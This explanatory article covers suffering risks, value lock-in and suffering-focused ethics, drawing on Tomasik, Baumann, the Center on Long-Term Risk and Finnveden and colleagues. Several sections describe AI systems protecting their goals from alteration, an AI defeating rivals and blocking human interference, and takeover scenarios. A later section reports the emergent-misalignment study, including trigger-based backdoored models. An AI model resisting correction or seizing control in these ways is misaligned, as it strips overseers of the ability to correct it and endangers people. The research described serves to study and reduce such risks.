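# Suffering-focused researchers on value lock-in and the risk of astronomical suffering

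## What suffering risks and value lock-in are, and who studies them

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values controls the future and is impossible or extremely difficult to change. Since the early 2010s, a small group of researchers has argued that lock-in could cause such suffering. Powerful artificial intelligence (AI) might make mistaken or indifferent values permanent, and a civilization that spread through space under those values might cause suffering for as long as it lasted. Most of these researchers hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering, especially intense suffering, over other goals.

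### Suffering risk and existential risk

In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), written for the research charity Center on Long-Term Risk, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor credit the essayist Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risk" in 2013. They distinguish suffering risks from existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as those that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Althaus and Gloor object that this definition groups events that only end humanity with events that fill the future with misery.

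In their example, the future already holds 10^35 happy individuals, and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. About one in ten billion individuals is then unhappy, and humanity has still realized nearly all of its potential. The event is therefore not an existential catastrophe, except in the weak sense that the future would have been even better if those individuals had been happy too. But it is plainly a suffering risk, because 10^25 is more than a quadrillion times the number of people now alive.

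Conversely, an AI that killed every human and left nothing sentient behind would be an existential catastrophe without astronomical suffering. Some scenarios involve both. The LessWrong entry *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* describes an AI that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilizations. Whether a suffering risk is also existential depends partly on what counts as humanity's "potential". Someone who thinks that humanity fulfils its potential only in a future free of severe suffering will class every suffering risk as existential.

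Researchers also disagree about how much suffering an outcome must involve to count as a suffering risk. Tobias Baumann, one of the main writers on the subject, requires several orders of magnitude more than exists at present. This excludes factory farming, though he treats it as the nearest precedent. Althaus and Gloor use a relative measure: the suffering must be significant compared with all the expected future suffering that people could influence. Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, a review of Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, finds Baumann's threshold too restrictive and would count any scenario with substantial suffering. Rozas also objects to using total suffering as the measure. If enough people lived wonderful lives across the universe and each felt mild discomfort for a few minutes, the total would be astronomical, and the definition would class that happy future as a suffering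 risk. This objection applies more to the definition's wording than to the underlying concern, since the outcomes these researchers want to prevent involve intense suffering, as the Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us* specifies.

### How suffering on that scale might arise

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the possibilities by mechanism.

- **Incidental** suffering is a by-product of some other aim. An AI system might run huge numbers of simulated minds in order to learn about human psychology, and those minds might be able to suffer.
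- **Agential** suffering is deliberate. Baumann's simplest example is sadism, which advanced technology could equip to do far more harm than any sadist has done so far.
- **Natural** suffering occurs without any powerful agent, as it would if wild animals on many planets endured hunger, disease and predation.

If humans carried wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, Baumann would call the resulting suffering incidental. He worries least about the natural type, partly because nobody has observed life beyond Earth.

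The incidental type requires no cruelty. People who buy cheap meat do not want animals to suffer, but the cheapest way to produce it causes suffering. Baumann also includes agents who would prefer a painless method but will not make the sacrifices it requires. This matters for lock-in because indifferent values, under which suffering is not a goal but counts for little or nothing, could be enough to produce a catastrophe.

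Two technologies could make suffering astronomical in scale. Space settlement would multiply the places where sentient beings could live, and artificial minds, if they can feel anything, might take few resources to create in large numbers. Whether they can feel anything is an unsettled question in the philosophy of mind. Baumann (2017) reports that most experts think digital sentience is possible in theory, but grants that it is by no means certain.

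No historical record exists from which to calculate the odds. Baumann, like Althaus and Gloor, argues that suffering risks are disjunctive, meaning that they could come about in many unrelated ways, so the chance of at least one may be considerable even if each is improbable. Rozas reports that in *Avoiding the Worst*, Baumann judges the probability to be at least 0.001. The argument behind this estimate is weaker to the extent that the routes share an assumption, and several of them depend on sentient software. Baumann presents his scenarios as informed guesses and suspects that dangers nobody has yet thought of may make up most of the risk.

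### Suffering-focused ethics

Suffering-focused views differ in how much they value things other than reducing suffering. The strictest is strong negative utilitarianism, which Knutsson and Vinding describe in a general introduction to these views as an impartial view concerned only with minimizing suffering or ill-being. A strong negative utilitarian must choose no world at all over a world of billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has called this implication absurd.

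Weaker views avoid that result. A weak negative utilitarian grants that happiness has value but holds that reducing suffering is generally more important. Other authors add duties and rights that protect life and autonomy, so that preventing suffering would not justify killing. Ohlsson (1979) instead proposed an absolute prohibition on benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when this means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. Knutsson and Vinding doubt that anything has positive value for its own sake, but their case does not depend on that doubt, and they note that many people with suffering-focused views do not share it. The Center on Long-Term Risk also takes a more moderate position than strict negative utilitarianism. It writes in *About us* that large amounts of happiness cannot "easily" outweigh extreme suffering, and that it pursues its priority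 within a "commonsensical value pluralism".

How much these differences matter in practice depends partly on what a person expects of the future. Althaus and Gloor propose comparing the ratio of happiness to suffering that a person expects the future to contain with that person's "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness needed to counterbalance one unit of suffering. Preventing human extinction is good by that person's values only if the expected ratio is higher than the exchange rate. For someone who expects a hundred units of happiness for each unit of suffering, preventing extinction is good if they think ten units would be enough, but not if they require a thousand. Althaus and Gloor think the true ratio is probably above one, perhaps well above it, but they reject the figure of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do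 the most good it can with limited resources) had given them in conversation. They urge people who share their priorities to cooperate with those trying to prevent extinction, and they do not conclude that anyone should work against human survival.

People who reject all suffering-focused views may still want suffering risks reduced, because almost every moral view counts involuntary suffering as bad and the amounts in question are enormous. Ordinary opinion may even lean slightly towards the suffering-focused side. The Center for Reducing Suffering's blog cites a 2022 study by Caviola and colleagues in which participants tended to give misery somewhat more weight than happiness of equal intensity. Another argument is that someone unsure which moral view is right might imagine a parliament in which each view holds seats in proportion to its plausibility. Althaus and Gloor expect that suffering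 reduction would win many votes there.

These arguments do not show that everyone should put suffering risks first. Althaus and Gloor concede that if future decision-makers care about both happiness and suffering, they could probably create more happiness than they could prevent suffering, which, for anyone who weighs the two almost equally, favours work on a flourishing future. They reply that a future with vast happiness and hardly any suffering is a small target, that steering away from the worst outcomes may be easier, and that very few people are trying to do so. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering, extinction and the absence of positive value together, partly because measures against one may increase another.

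### Value lock-in

The philosopher William MacAskill discusses value lock-in at length in the book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). *What is lock-in*, a survey of how different writers have used the idea, paraphrases MacAskill's notion as a single ideology, set of ideologies or value system taking control of part or all of the world and persisting for an extremely long time. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses a broader notion of lock-in, which covers events that make values, distributions of power or institutional arrangements effectively permanent. For example, a dynasty that ruled for ten thousand years while its beliefs kept changing would have locked in power but not values.

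Value lock-in can involve good values or bad ones. A permanent commitment to preventing torture would count, and so would permanent indifference to it. Suffering risks do not require lock-in, since a war between spacefaring powers might cause astronomical suffering and then end. Lock-in makes the suffering last and removes any chance to correct a mistake. People who object to factory farming today can campaign against it, and a legislature can ban it. Baumann (2017) acknowledges reasons to expect the harms of past technologies to be temporary, but warns that this may not hold in every case. A civilization with locked-in values would be an exception.

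AI matters to the argument because it might remove the usual causes of change. Software can copy itself and does not age, so a ruling ideology that relied on it "could in principle persist as long as civilization does" (MacAskill, quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*).

The possibility of lock-in also bears on whether anyone today can usefully influence the distant future. Later events may swamp the effects of most present efforts. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* proposes two ways around this difficulty. People can look for developments in the coming decades that might "lock in states" of enormous suffering, or they can help later generations act on the better information they will have. The *Beginner's guide* identifies the deployment of powerful AI agents as an important risk factor for lock-in. The word "states" covers more than values, since a permanent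 conflict could lock in suffering even if none of the parties had wanted it.

### The researchers and their organizations

Much of this literature starts from Tomasik's essays. In a 2017 introduction, Baumann recommends two of them. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* covers how such suffering could come about, and *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* compares AI scenarios by the suffering they might contain.

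The older of the two organizations that specialize in suffering risks began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. It became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020, around the time it moved to London. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the old name had seemed "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group. Its staff left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity and activism. CLR has been an independent British charity since the end of 2021. In 2025, its executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down, and one of the two successors left within months.

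Baumann, a former quantitative trader, and Magnus Vinding, who wrote *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020. In late 2026 it had the equivalent of about three full-time staff and was trying to raise $100,000 to hire one or two researchers on AI or space governance. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) lists ways in which suffering risks might arise, and at least two of them involve permanence. An authoritarian world government could leave little opportunity for reform, and conflict between AI systems could "lock in" enormous suffering. The list also includes extremist beliefs embedded in powerful AI agents.

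Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) is the fullest introduction to the field, though Rozas's summary of it does not mention lock-in. The closest theme in the summary is moral advocacy, or efforts to spread particular moral values. Baumann considers the values of future people one of the strongest influences on the far future and recommends work now to widen the circle of beings they care about. He warns that this work could backfire if it provoked conflict or spread the wrong values.

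The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes two current research programmes, one on harmful propensities in AI systems, such as spite and sadism, and one on failures of cooperation between those systems. The cooperation programme does involve a lock-in problem, but it concerns bargaining methods rather than the values of a whole civilization. The programme promotes "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with, and CLR's researchers fear that early decisions in AI development could rule out adopting them. Neither organization has a research programme on value lock-in itself, and the case about it has to be assembled from essays that several people wrote at different times, for different purposes, and without always agreeing.

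Those essays bear on a choice facing people whose first concern is to prevent astronomical suffering. If AI may soon be able to make some set of values permanent, they could try to find good values and lock them in, or they could try to avoid every lock-in and keep options open for better-informed descendants. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) give a reason for caution about the first option: AI that faithfully followed today's values could preserve today's moral blind spots, "locking them in as durable features of the future". The second option assumes that our descendants will decide well and will still be able to act.

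## How fixed values could lead to suffering on a vast scale

Both options presuppose that AI could make a set of values permanent, which no human institution has managed to do. The argument that it could starts from an agent's incentive to protect its goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined an agent that loves and collects books until an arsonist alters it to enjoy burning them. It would then destroy its collection, which is a terrible outcome by its original standards, so an agent able to foresee this would go to great lengths to stop anyone from altering its goals. Tomasik uses the example in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* to explain the appeal of goal preservation, which means keeping goals from changing except in ways that the current goals approve of. The incentive does not depend on what the goals are, so an AI would have it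 whether it was meant to prevent torture or to produce steel.

### How goals could become permanent

People try to preserve their goals too, through means such as marriage vows and corporate bylaws. They often fail, partly because people, unlike software, cannot be copied exactly or have their minds restored to an earlier state. Tomasik compares goal preservation to a hole on a golf course. A ball rolling around at random may eventually drop in, and it then stays there until something knocks it out. He adds that the ball might never find the hole, or might be easy to dislodge.

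A civilization whose goals had settled in this way would be in a persistent state, a condition of the world that lasts for a very long time once it begins. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide*, suggests that the first AI able to defeat rival AIs and lock in its own goals, which would include preventing humans from interfering with them, could start such a state. The argument applies only to the extent that the AI is an agent that pursues goals for their own sake.

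Humans could also use AI to make their own values permanent. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make this feasible. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, they argue, it could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

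Storage is the easiest part. The chance that random damage will corrupt most copies of a piece of data falls exponentially with the number of copies, and copies in distant places would survive any local disaster. The institution could store whole artificial minds, and perhaps emulations of human brains, which would preserve far more than a written constitution does. It could restart a stored mind to ask what it thinks of a new technology, which nobody can do with the people who wrote the Bible.

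Error correction protects stored data, but keeping working AI systems loyal is harder. An AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning may change its goals if they are not cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution restart an unaltered copy for every momentous decision and reset ordinary systems often. Less experienced versions could supervise more experienced ones, and a majority vote among many systems could cancel out random drift. If the institution still feared drift, it could forbid certain kinds of philosophy or stop technological progress.

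Such an institution might also escape what brought down earlier regimes. Hitler wanted his Reich to last a thousand years, but foreign armies defeated it after twelve. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Loyal machines would not join a coup, and AI systems need not age, although ageing may matter less than people assume. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that dictators would stay in power only four years longer on average if they did not age.

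Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift. They are most confident about a few million years on Earth, because a completely stagnant society could last that long. Their confidence depends on people learning to give AI the goals they intend, which they acknowledge nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If this isn't solved in time, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in control.

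### Doubts about goal preservation

*AGI and Lock-in* discusses what is possible much more than what is likely. Tomasik considers it very unclear whether a future civilization would preserve its goals, and leans towards thinking that preserving them would be hard.

One of Tomasik's reasons is that there may be no single set of goals to preserve. The parts of an ecosystem or economy interact without a shared aim, and advanced AIs might too. If a society's "goals" emerge from such interactions, they will change as its membership changes. Tomasik grants that a central government might impose one set of values on every mind. Totalitarian states have tried this with only brief success, but a digital state could edit rebellious impulses out of its subjects' code and watch them constantly.

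Software is also easy to edit, which makes permanent values less likely. Human values have kept some common core, presumably in part because human brains resemble one another and evolve slowly. Programmers, or the AI itself, could change a computer system's goals much faster. Tomasik expects AGI to speed up goal drift unless someone works hard to preserve the original goals.

Self-improvement creates a further difficulty, and Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to explain it. An AI that improves itself makes many successive changes, and each one it has not proved correct has some independent chance of corrupting its goals. Even if that chance were one in a hundred million, the AI would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of keeping its goals intact through a billion changes. Yudkowsky proposes building an AI that proves its changes correct. Tomasik doubts that this will work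 for large learning systems whose inner workings are hard to interpret, especially because a less intelligent system would have to verify a more intelligent successor.

Similar arithmetic can suggest that lock-in is likely. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if the world has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a yearly chance of one in a million, the probability of avoiding every such state for ten million years is again about 1 in 22,000. Whether the world stays locked in therefore depends largely on how small the chance of leaving a stable state can become. Redundant copies can make storage errors extremely rare, but nobody has a comparable guarantee about the effects of learning.

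Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether a single power would dominate. A dominant institution could use slow, wasteful checks and ban AI systems that skipped them. An AI with rivals might have to upgrade itself quickly and accept the risk to its goals. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, expects competition to shift AIs' values even if their designers isolate the code that contains them. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore makes its strongest case for a world that has already united, and Tomasik's doubts apply most to one where AIs compete.

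Values might conceivably become fixed without a central power. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that machines could adopt their owners' values more faithfully than children or employees do, and that more of the world's income would come from investments. People might then keep their initial share of the world's wealth and the influence it brought. Tomasik replies that some investors will do much better than others and that wars and revolutions will redistribute property, often by targeting particular groups. Christiano conceded that the argument implies constant shares only on average, and did not think its conclusion very likely.

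### Drift before values become fixed

Even if values eventually become permanent, they may no longer be recognizably human by then. Tomasik imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices its ancestors' tails getting longer and concludes that tails will lengthen forever. He thinks people make the same mistake when they project the last few centuries' decline in deliberate cruelty into the distant future. He argues that it would be surprising if, out of all the forms of life in Earth's history, twenty-first-century humans were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years.

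Finnveden and colleagues give a reason to expect stabilization sooner. If AGI greatly accelerated technological and political change, people might live through several upheavals in a short time. Leaders who wanted only to survive and keep power for the rest of their lives might have to make society much more stable, and they could then extend that stability with little extra effort. They would not need to choose permanent values at the start, because they could tighten control over decades or centuries as they became surer of what they wanted.

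If values stabilized that early, the permanent values could resemble today's, including the disregard for most animals. After a long period of drift, today's attitudes would be a poor guide to the final values. The possibility of such drift weakens the prediction that current moral errors will last forever, but it offers little reassurance about suffering, since drift is no reason to expect the final values to be more compassionate.

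### From indifferent values to suffering

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes several reasons why a civilization indifferent to suffering might create minds that suffer. In Baumann's terms, the resulting suffering would be incidental. Such a civilization could contain little suffering if it had no use for these minds.

A superintelligence might create suffering through research. To estimate what kinds of alien life exist, it might simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets. If the simulations were detailed enough for the animals in them to feel anything, most of those animals would die in pain soon after birth. A civilization might also simulate battles to plan for war. DiGiovanni notes that removing the suffering could make a simulation less accurate, or could take effort that an indifferent civilization would not make.

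Suffering might also occur inside ordinary computation. A large AI system could rely on huge numbers of smaller learning processes, some of which might resemble the processes behind pain in human brains closely enough to involve suffering. Tomasik calls these "suffering subroutines". The risk depends heavily on how hard it is to build useful minds that do not suffer. DiGiovanni writes that a catastrophe from exploited digital workers is unlikely by default if this is very easy. But a civilization indifferent to suffering would have little reason to build such minds if they took more resources. Some researchers also argue that designers could efficiently make digital minds happy, and that happy minds might do more work.

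Settlers might carry wildlife to other planets, or send out capsules of simple organisms from which animals could later evolve. Some people regard spreading life as a duty. Tomasik thinks deliberately sending life to other planets is probably a bigger long-term problem than making planets habitable for settlers. He argues that making planets habitable may never matter much, because it would take at least thousands of years, and digital minds that do not need habitable planets should exist by then.

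The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* adds factory farming "expanded to feed a population at cosmic scale". According to the *Beginner's guide*, the number of land animals killed for meat rose from about 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. But cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, might end the demand for farmed animals long before anyone settles another planet. Factory farming is evidence that indifference can cause enormous suffering, but weaker evidence that the industry itself will spread through space.

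An AI whose goals had nothing to do with humans could still produce these outcomes. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Tomasik points out that turning planets into paperclips would require scientific research, which might include experiments on sentient creatures, and a large workforce of intelligent robots, some of which might be sentient. He thinks some AIs of this kind would cause much more suffering than an AI with humane values, while others would cause less.

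### Tomasik's estimate

Tomasik estimated a probability of about 70 percent that, if humans or their descendants settle space, settlement would cause more suffering than it reduced. He presented this as a personal judgment in an essay first written in 2011 and last updated in 2019. The figure counts only suffering, not happiness or any other good that settlement might bring, so a person could accept it and still favour settlement. It also leaves out the effects of compromise, such as a bargain in which people who prioritise reducing suffering accept settlement in return for safeguards. The 70 percent includes outcomes with only a slight net increase in suffering, so it is not the probability of a suffering risk. It also does not assume that any values become permanent.

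Tomasik argues that most ways space settlement could reduce suffering have counterparts that would increase it at least as much. For example, the philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to help suffering animals on other planets. But nobody has found any such animals, and settlers might prefer to leave wild habitats alone. Even if every reachable planet had suffering wildlife and the settlers were committed to helping it, Tomasik would expect total suffering to rise. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilization that captured more of that energy could run vastly more minds, and unless very few of them suffered, their suffering would outweigh what the rescuers had prevented.

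The comparison changes if aliens would settle the same region in humanity's absence. In an illustrative calculation, Tomasik assigns a harm of 1 to settlement by aliens and 0.5 to settlement under more compassionate human values. If those values were certain to stay in control, settlement from Earth would be the lesser harm whenever the chance of aliens coming instead was above 50 percent. If there is an even chance that human values lose control and settlement from Earth becomes as harmful as settlement by aliens, the expected harm of settlement from Earth rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the chance of aliens coming instead would have to exceed 75 percent. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident about aliens, but admits that other assumptions could reverse the result.

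### Why greater intelligence might not correct the error

Tomasik disagrees with people who believe that a sufficiently advanced AI would correct mistaken values by discovering the moral truth and acting on it. He argues that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, counts against the existence of moral truths, and that a superintelligence might know such a truth and not care. Many brilliant people know how much suffering meat production causes and eat meat anyway, and an artificial mind might have no empathy at all.

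Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral truths exist, and an appeal to simplicity will not persuade most of those who think they do. The example of meat-eating is a stronger argument because it does not depend on whether moral truths exist. But it relies on an analogy with people, whose habits and appetites compete with their moral beliefs, and an AI might have no such conflict.

Finnveden and colleagues concede that if some moral views are objectively correct, institutions that pursue philosophy ambitiously might all come to behave similarly, whatever values they started with. Lasting moral error would then be possible only for institutions that refused to investigate certain questions. But refusing to investigate is one way an institution could protect its values from drift, so those in power might prevent people from discovering a moral truth that would have persuaded them.

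### Locking in present attitudes

In 2026 two publications applied the argument to values that are common now. Leighton and Veldran distinguish suffering that results from human misuse of AI, from uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and from uncontrolled AI "aligned with flawed values". An AI in the third category would have learned human values accurately, including people's low regard for some kinds of suffering, and people could no longer correct it. It might expand factory farming or the suffering of wild animals, or pursue some other measure of success and neglect suffering. It might also create many more human lives like those of today, including lives with severe chronic suffering. Several of these harms also appear in the other two categories, but the third differs in that solving the technical problem of alignment would not remove it.

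Stewart, in *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, describes three overlapping ways in which harm to animals could become locked in.

- An AI takes control of society's main institutions. It shares the widespread human indifference to animals, and values the beauty of nature above the welfare of the individual animals that starve or fall to predators.
- A small group of people uses AI to set up a permanent world government. Some of them care about animals, but too few make animals a priority, and surveillance rules out political opposition. Pets of the wealthy live fairly well while factory farming intensifies.
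- Animal advocates lose their influence. Mass unemployment leaves them struggling to support their families, or addictive entertainment makes people stop caring, while AI helps the industries that use animals to produce highly persuasive advertising.

Stewart does not estimate how likely any of these scenarios is. The decline of animal advocacy is the least clearly permanent, because a movement that lost its money and audience might recover unless something else prevented it. The two takeovers would include a way to suppress opposition.

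Other people who work on animal welfare are more hopeful. In March 2026 an online forum for effective altruists debated whether AGI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals. Tremlett (2026) posted a summary of the debate, written by the AI model Claude, in *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*. According to the summary, Simon Eckerström Liedholm of the Wild Animal Initiative gave animals only about a 30 percent chance of a good outcome if humans had one, largely because the most likely route to alignment would lock in current values. Aidan Kankyoku put the chance at about 70 percent. The main argument for optimism was that alternatives to meat would become cheaper than farming animals in a very rich society. Hannah McKay, an animal welfare researcher at Rethink Priorities, was less sure that wealth would help, because rich countries have industrialized animal farming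 even as their citizens reported more concern for animals.

A participant who posts as Jo thought AGI would probably be good for animals in most scenarios, but that the bad scenarios were much worse than the good ones were good. He worried about the spread of wildlife to other planets. He put the chance of this at 0.1 percent or less if an AI escaped human control, and guessed that it was at least ten times higher if an AI served humans well.

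## Why trying to give AI the right values permanently could backfire

An AI that learned human values perfectly would inherit people's moral blind spots. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes another risk, which he calls a near miss. An attempt to give AI human values might almost succeed and cause far more suffering than if nobody had tried. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would create sentient creatures only if they helped it do so, but one with nearly human values might create enormous numbers of them for their own sake and get something important about them wrong.

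### SignFlip

Tomasik develops the argument through two imagined cases. In SignFlip, an AI has a utility function (a rule that scores every possible outcome) that perfectly describes human values. Its makers tell it to maximize the score, but a cosmic ray hits the computer and flips a plus sign to a minus. The AI then minimizes the score and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. The more precisely the function describes human values, the worse the result, because the lowest-scoring outcomes more closely match what people would hate most.

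Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays. He worries slightly more about human slips. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about an email that appeared to come from Google. One of them, Charles Delavan, replied that it was "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate", a slip that reversed his meaning, whereas a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

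Reversing the sign of an AI's goal matters most to people who want to minimize something already rare. Someone who wants to maximize paperclips has little to lose, since most futures contain hardly any anyway, but people who want to reduce suffering could lose a great deal. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will by default contain one millionth (10^-6) of the suffering that is physically possible.

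If the maximum possible suffering is 1, the expected amount without any attempt to make the AI oppose suffering is 10^-6. A perfectly successful attempt would reduce this to zero, but a sign flip, which would make the AI seek suffering instead of opposing it, would raise it to 1. If the probability of a flip is p and the attempt otherwise succeeds perfectly, the expected suffering after an attempt is p. The attempt therefore does more harm than good whenever p is greater than one in a million. If p were one in 100,000, expected suffering would be ten times what it would be without the attempt.

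The result depends on the default figure, which Tomasik did not base on evidence. If the future would otherwise contain a thousandth of all possible suffering, the attempt would be worthwhile as long as the probability of a flip was below one in a thousand.

A more serious problem is that the calculation counts the risk of a flip only when someone specifies concern for suffering. An AI with ordinary human values would already oppose torture, so reversing those values would produce torture even without a special concern for suffering. If this reversed AI would cause 90 percent of the maximum, adding the special concern would make a flip worse by only 10 percent of the maximum, and the threshold would rise to about one in 100,000. The addition matters more when it covers beings that most people ignore. A reversed AI would have little reason to torment insects unless advocates had first persuaded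 people to value them.

Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and reaches no overall conclusion about whether near misses make concern for suffering harmful. He suspects that such concern does a lot of good among people who can research these questions, but he is less sure about trying to write it into an AI's goals.

### MisconfiguredMinds

In Tomasik's second case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. Its understanding of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates abnormal brains that suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The suffering would be far less dense than in SignFlip because the AI is not aiming for it, but Tomasik still finds the prospect terrifying. He considers this case perhaps slightly more realistic than SignFlip. It is also harder to guard against, because checking for a misplaced minus sign would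 not reveal the mistake.

Wider moral concern could also make this outcome worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so if the computing power needed to simulate a brain were proportional to its number of neurons, an AI could simulate about 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Many animal advocates value a cow at more than a twenty-eighth of a human. By their standards, an AI that had learned to value cows could create more sentience with the same resources, and more suffering if it simulated the cows' minds incorrectly. Tomasik offers this as a crude illustration, since the computing power needed might depend more on connections between neurons or on something else.

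Choosing a different moral view would not protect against both cases. Someone who thought that only happiness mattered would be relatively safe in SignFlip, because an AI with that view reversed would prevent happiness but would not try to cause suffering. The same person would be at risk in MisconfiguredMinds, because they would want to fill space with happy minds. A negative utilitarian would not attempt that, but would face the greatest risk in SignFlip.

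### Alignment research and the risk of a near miss

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Tomasik compares its effect on near misses to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of either zero or 100 percent. The risk of a near miss would be close to zero with no alignment research, because an AI might then pursue something as alien as paperclips, and zero with perfect alignment research, because the AI would have human values. The risk peaks somewhere in between. More research increases the risk until that peak and reduces it afterwards, and nobody knows which side of the peak the field is on now.

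Current language models make the starting point of the curve less certain. They learn from huge amounts of human writing, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *a case for model persona research* observes that they seem to absorb human values, traits and patterns of thought from it. An AI built this way would have some grasp of human values even if its developers did no alignment research, so stopping the research would not necessarily bring the risk of a near miss back to zero.

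The curve also leaves out every other cause of suffering. Tomasik does not think it is obvious that near-miss AI would cause more suffering overall than AI with alien goals or AI with accurate human values. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the most extreme agony, such as being eaten alive, whereas an AI with the goal of making paperclips would have no objection to simulating such agony for research. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand sentience and so create much less of it than an AI with accurate human values would.

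On the other hand, something close to SignFlip would be so terrible that even a small chance of it might make near-miss AI especially dangerous. Tomasik says he does not know enough to have a firm opinion. He also points out that on many moral views, alignment has major benefits the curve does not show, because an AI with alien goals would not promote happiness. He thinks people worried about near misses could achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

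### Keeping AI away from the worst outcomes

Some precautions are ordinary engineering, such as having independent teams each write down the AI's goals and compare the results, or routinely checking for reversed signs. Tomasik also recommends work on a broader principle, "separation from hyperexistential risk" (the risk of an outcome worse than extinction). The principle is to keep an AI's goals so far from such outcomes that no small error could make it pursue them.

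An AI with the single task of curing a disease would satisfy this principle better than one with a complete account of what people value. If the first AI's goal were reversed, it might spread the disease, but it would not have a detailed description of everything people fear. Locking in good values, however, seems to require an AI with the kind of complete account that would make a reversal so dangerous.

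The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) takes a related approach in its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, which says that if an AI fails to learn the intended goals, it would be better for it to be indifferent to people than malicious. An indifferent AI could still cause vast suffering, through simulations or exploited digital workers, but a malicious one would create suffering on purpose. CLR is particularly concerned about spite (a desire to harm others, even at some cost to oneself), sadism and punitiveness.

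Removing these traits might also have bad effects, because an AI that never punished anyone might be unable to deter aggression, and others could exploit it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* therefore proposes studying which punishment policies would preserve deterrence without encouraging vengefulness. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) adds that many intuitive ways of reducing the risk of astronomical suffering backfire, and describes the Center's work on tools for checking whether an attempt to reduce spite would make things worse.

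### How harmful traits arise in language models

CLR's researchers study these traits through "personas", which they define loosely as collections of tendencies that go together. In human writing, for example, a character who lies is often also cruel. A language model that has learned this association may become more cruel when its developers unintentionally train it to deceive. On this view, training for one kind of behaviour can also bring out the other traits in a persona, including unintended ones.

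The best-known evidence comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models including OpenAI's GPT-4o additional training on examples of code with security flaws, without any warning to the user about the flaws. When they then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, some answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, and others contained malicious advice. The share of such answers reached 50 percent in some cases. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

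The apparent intention behind the code mattered. The broader misbehaviour did not appear in a control experiment where the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The team also trained models to write insecure code only after a particular trigger. Those models gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a test without it would have missed the problem.

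Training material that looks harmless can also have this effect. In a second experiment, listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on statements of unpopular taste in subjects such as music and architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9 percent of the questions from the original study. Further tests indicated that the preferences had this effect because they were unpopular. Developers who try to teach an AI a set of values could likewise change its character in ways that are not apparent from their examples.

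CLR's researchers helped develop a partial remedy called "inoculation prompting". They add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it when the model goes into use. In a simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction told the model to speak Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered in English after the instruction was removed. The method also reduced emergent misalignment.

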